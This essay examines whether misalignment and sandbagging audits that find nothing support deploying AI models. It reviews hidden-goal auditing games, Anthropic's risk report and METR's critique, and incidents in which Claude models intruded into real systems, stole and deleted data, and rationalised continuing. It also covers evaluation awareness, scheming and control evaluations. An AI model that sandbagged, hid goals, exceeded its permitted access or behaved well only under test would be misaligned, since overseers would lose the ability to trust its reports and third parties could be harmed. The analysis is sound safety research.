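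In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and traced the decision to sandbag to a single direction in the activations. Resetting it to the value it has when the model answers honestly, at the right stage of the computation, restored the full ability. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would first have to find that direction and its honest value, and larger models may not store the decision in a single direction.

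If the model searching for flaws might be holding back, a developer can instead use an older model that is too weak to deceive anyone, though it will find fewer flaws. A strong model that finds 90% of flaws when it tries, but holds back a quarter of the time, misses 32.5% of them. An honest model that finds half the flaws misses more on its own, but together the two would miss only about 16% if their misses were independent. They probably aren't, because the flaws a strong model might conceal include subtle ones that a weak model can't detect.

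The developer could also use two strong models from unrelated sources. If each independently had the same 25% chance of holding back, both would miss a flaw about 11% of the time, compared with 26% for two copies of one model. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so they may hold back for the same reasons. Human experts are less likely to share those reasons, but they are slower, and the strongest models may find flaws that no person would.

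### Tasks without known answers

Nearly all the successes above come from tasks with checkable answers, such as coding problems with tests and multiple-choice questions with answer keys. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction, where sandbagging may be harder to detect.

The best remedies fail on such tasks. Nobody has correct answers to train on. Reinforcement learning needs a judge who can tell good work from bad, and a judge who can't will reward a plausible failure as much as a success. Comparing two descriptions of a task also requires some way to score the results. Developers can then only hope that honest effort on tasks they can mark will carry over to those they can't. Oak's sandbagging on one kind of task survived training on others, which is a reason not to rely on this. A model that recognised which of its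 work people could check might do all of that well and hold back on the rest.

Searching a new system for flaws is a task of this kind. A reported flaw is often easy to verify, so developers can train a model to report more of them. But when the model reports no flaws, they can't check that answer without knowing whether there were any to find. Planting flaws gives them some cases with known answers. The model's record on those cases helps them interpret a report of no flaws elsewhere only if the model can't tell planted flaws from real ones.

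## Can a search for misalignment that finds nothing support deployment?

Before a developer gives a powerful model to customers or its own staff, it needs some reason to think that the model isn't pursuing goals of its own. The developer might look for one in an *alignment audit*, a search of the model's behaviour or internals for goals or conduct that the developer did not intend. Auditors question the model, put it in invented situations where it could misbehave, read its reasoning, study its activations and look through its training data. If they find nothing serious, the developer may cite the result as evidence that the model is safe to deploy.

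How strongly a search that finds nothing supports deployment depends on how often the auditors would find a bad goal if the model had one. The obvious way to estimate this is to hide a bad goal in a model and see how often auditors find it.

### Games with a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret aim. Developers often train models with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of a person. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about odd biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, so it seemed to have picked up a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers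 also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams who didn't know the aim had three days to find it. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, and failed.

With three successes in three attempts, we can be 95% confident only that the detection power is at least 37%. The teams all examined the same model, and its training data contained documents about the preferences it exploited. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such evidence in the training data. None of the teams examined a model without a hidden goal, so the game provides no estimate of the false alarm rate. False alarms were the main problem for the auditors in AISI's sandbagging game.

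Anthropic later had AI agents play the game. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken, Rowan Wang and colleagues reported that a single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and that a system that pooled the findings of many attempts found it 42% of the time. A developer who ran one agent once and found nothing would have learned very little.

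*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a country. None of the models revealed its hidden behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent audited them with different sets of tools, and some tools that worked well when tested on their own did not help the agent.

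Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations, and stronger training against confessing made the audit harder still. This makes it hard to apply a success rate measured on planted goals to accidental ones, because nobody knows which kind of planted goal an accidental one would resemble.

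### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses results like these in a full argument. According to The Next Web, the company published it on August 14, and it covers the period to July 15. The section on misalignment is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release.

The argument classifies misalignment as known or unknown, and as either *pervasive*, affecting the model's conduct nearly everywhere, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in certain situations. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment can end in catastrophe only if the model has it, can act on it unnoticed, and gets past the safeguards. Anthropic rates each condition in words.

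| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Do the models have strong covert capabilities? | Unlikely |
| Do they have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment? | Very unlikely |
| – judging by experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| – judging by experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| – judging by how these models were trained | Somewhat unlikely |
| – judging by the alignment assessment | Unlikely |
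| If they did have it, would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? | Somewhat likely |

At least three of these answers depend on null results. The claim about covert capabilities (abilities a model can use without anyone noticing) is an inability argument, which would fail if the model had hidden those abilities during testing.

The claim about adversarial training uses a more unusual search, in which researchers look for training methods that would make a model dangerous. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) described the "difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned research models". If people struggle to create such a model deliberately, ordinary training is less likely to create one by accident. But the search covers only the training methods that the researchers thought of, and a full commercial training run may have effects that a smaller experiment does not. "Somewhat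 unlikely" seems a fair rating given this kind of evidence.

The alignment assessment is the audit itself. Anthropic concludes from this assessment alone that severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" only by adding the other three lines of evidence. The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four lines are at least partly independent. They aren't fully independent, because experience with earlier models comes partly from earlier audits. A blind spot shared by all of Anthropic's audits would weaken both that experience and the current assessment as evidence.

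The audit and the claim about covert capabilities are connected in a similar way. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and that 10 of those 100 also have strong covert capabilities. An audit catches 90% of the misaligned models without such capabilities but only 10% of those with them, because they are better at hiding. It passes 18 misaligned models along with the 900 aligned ones, and 9 of the 18 have strong covert capabilities. So about 1% of the models that pass are both misaligned and covertly capable. Someone who assumed that the two properties were still independent after the audit would multiply the 2% of passing models that are misaligned by the original 10% rate of covert capability, and get 0.2%.

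Anthropic concedes four limitations relevant to this worry. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The company's confidence has also declined over the past year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models then deployed very low but not fully negligible. In 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low "but higher than for previous models", and its August rating was "low" rather than very low.

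### What METR made of it

METR, the non-profit that had reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. It called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

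That last doubt is about detection power, and it explains why capability mattered so much to the verdict. If a model is too weak to do catastrophic damage, its goals matter less, and so does the quality of any audit of them. An audit with unknown detection power can't replace evidence that the model is too weak to do such damage. METR could therefore accept Anthropic's conclusion while relying only a little on the audit.

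A safety conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities needs a new argument for every stronger model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already based its judgement of low risk partly on limited capabilities, and had warned that misaligned reasoning could go undetected. In its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again doubted how sensitive the alignment assessment was, and pointed to misbehaviour it had missed. Models improved a great deal between the first and last of these reviews, so the argument from limited capabilities, which METR found most convincing, was also weakening fastest.

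The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could redact or veto what they wrote. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had found the public version moderately reassuring, presuming that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These may not have been the worst, but they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

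### The attacks that audits did not predict

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic learned how its audits had performed on some real misbehaviour. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Two of them told Anthropic they had not noticed, PBS reported.

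In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. A fourth incident became known later.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, took user data and deleted records |
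| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, and stopped when it realised they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic's pre-release audits had recorded milder versions of this conduct. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic wrote in a later analysis that the audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

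The incidents thus served as an accidental positive control. The flaw was present, and the auditors who examined the models before release had underestimated it. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task, so the flaw should have been fairly easy to find with the right test.

For the same reason, the incidents don't refute Anthropic's claim that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. They are more relevant to another claim in its August argument, that the expected harm from *known* misalignment is low. Anthropic already knew that its models could be reckless, but says the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences could be.

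In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with altered evidence. When the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and concedes that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. Auditors who rely on a model's stated reasons risk making the same mistake.

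The search for incidents was itself a search for flaws, and its first null result was wrong because the AI agent Anthropic used to select the 141,000 records overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these tests in August, while gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The tests contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Reading the original 141,000 records more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because it wasn't among them.

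Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million records for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding four out of four shows with 95% confidence that the search would catch at least 47% of such incidents. That estimate is too high, because the searchers already knew what these four looked like. Claude might also excuse the same conduct as the models under review. METR's investigation is a more independent check, since it gives outsiders access to Anthropic's staff and to records from beyond the period of the incidents.

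Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case that none of these searches was about. AISI reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic has since built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 went wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. It is hard to say how worrying the 30% is, because a model might behave better if it thought the damage would be real, or it might decide, as Mythos 5 did, that the real world was a simulation.

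*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. It weakens the evidence from an audit that finds nothing, because the auditor wants to know how the model behaves in use but learns only how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. This can happen without any secret plan on the model's part, since training rewards good conduct in situations that look like training, and the model may have learned to behave best in those situations.

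Signs that models suspect they are being tested have become very common. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. According to AISI's December 2026 report on how AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The tests were different, so the two percentages can't measure a trend precisely, but test design alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

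*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), by the trade publication Help Net Security, describes Anthropic's tests of the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This improvement is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement is probably real, since Anthropic added training aimed at this kind of conduct after earlier incidents, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

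An audit could lose much of its evidence if the model suspects that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test scenarios, its rate of misbehaviour in similar situations is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the model voices suspicion of a test in 960 of them and an auditor counts only the other 40, that upper limit rises to about 7.2%. The new limit is too high if suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, and too low if the model also has suspicions that it doesn't voice.

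Auditors can respond by making their tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of actual use. Realism is harder to achieve when testing for larger harms. It is easy to fake an ordinary request to tidy up some code, but much harder to fake a believable chance to take control of a company's computers, and those rare situations matter most for catastrophe.

### Could an audit clear a schemer?

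The hardest case for an audit is a *scheming* model, one that behaves well under testing so that it will be deployed and can pursue other goals later. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2024 that testing behaviour is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that a model isn't scheming. A schemer should misbehave only when it thinks it has a real opportunity, so testers have to create a fake opportunity that a capable and suspicious model would believe is real. If the model then behaves well, it may have recognised the test.

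A bad result can also be hard to interpret. A model that isn't scheming might do something harmful in a contrived scene because it is playing along with what looks like fiction or has misunderstood the situation. If honest and scheming models fail a test at the same rate, a pass is no evidence that a model isn't scheming.

The blogger nostalgebraist had a similar reaction to the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's long report on its tests of the model: "if the model were deceptive and misaligned, wouldn't you have observed the same things". nostalgebraist didn't believe the model was deceptive, but said that very little of this confidence came from evidence in the system card.

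This objection holds for behavioural tests that the model recognises as tests. It is less convincing against other kinds of audit, because auditors can look for things that a schemer may find harder to control. In the 2025 game, the teams that could see the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask questions failed. Experiments on models during training can also show how a tendency arises. After the incidents, for example, Anthropic found that biased reasoning didn't increase during reinforcement learning, and that adding more alignment training reduced it. Nobody has measured how reliably any of these methods detects a capable schemer, because there is no confirmed one to test them on.

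The methods have some value against misbehaviour short of scheming, which so far includes nearly all the misbehaviour developers have documented. An audit that often catches recklessness or flattery removes many bad models from consideration, even if it would miss a model that lies carefully. A developer can then add evidence with different weaknesses, such as the model's limited capability, which doesn't depend on its motives. Months of real use without serious harm add evidence from situations nobody staged. But a patient schemer could also behave well for months, and a January incident in Anthropic's own records went unnoticed until August.

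Outsiders can weigh this mixture only if they can see it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests whose results companies publish. Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking companies' claims and more producing varied, detailed evidence that other scientists can interpret for themselves. Anthropic's account of the incidents partly meets this standard, since the company published the full record of the Mythos 5 run. The August review of misalignment risk met it less well, since withheld examples affected METR's view of the monitoring.

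### Testing the safeguards instead

Since an audit may miss a hostile model, a developer can also ask whether its safeguards would stop one from causing harm. A *control evaluation* tests this with a stand-in, usually a model that researchers have instructed or trained to cause harm. If the safeguards stop the stand-in, the developer infers that they would also stop a hostile model. Clymer and colleagues treat control as a separate type of argument in a safety case because it doesn't assume that the model is aligned.

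The inference holds only if the stand-in is at least as capable as the model it represents. Its testers must have brought out its full ability, and it must be trying its best. It must also know at least as much about the safeguards. A hostile model might have read about them in its training data or learned about them in its daily work, and a stand-in that starts without that knowledge could fail for lack of it.

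The third condition is the most difficult. The natural stand-in is a copy of the deployed model, which automatically satisfies the first condition. But if the model is hostile, the copy has a motive to fail the test deliberately and make the safeguards look strong. A different model may try harder but be less capable. People can also play the attacker, though they may not match the model's speed or way of thinking.

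Anthropic's ratings leave a substantial chance that safeguards will fail. It calls them "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment in most internal use, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, in which case the audit has already failed.
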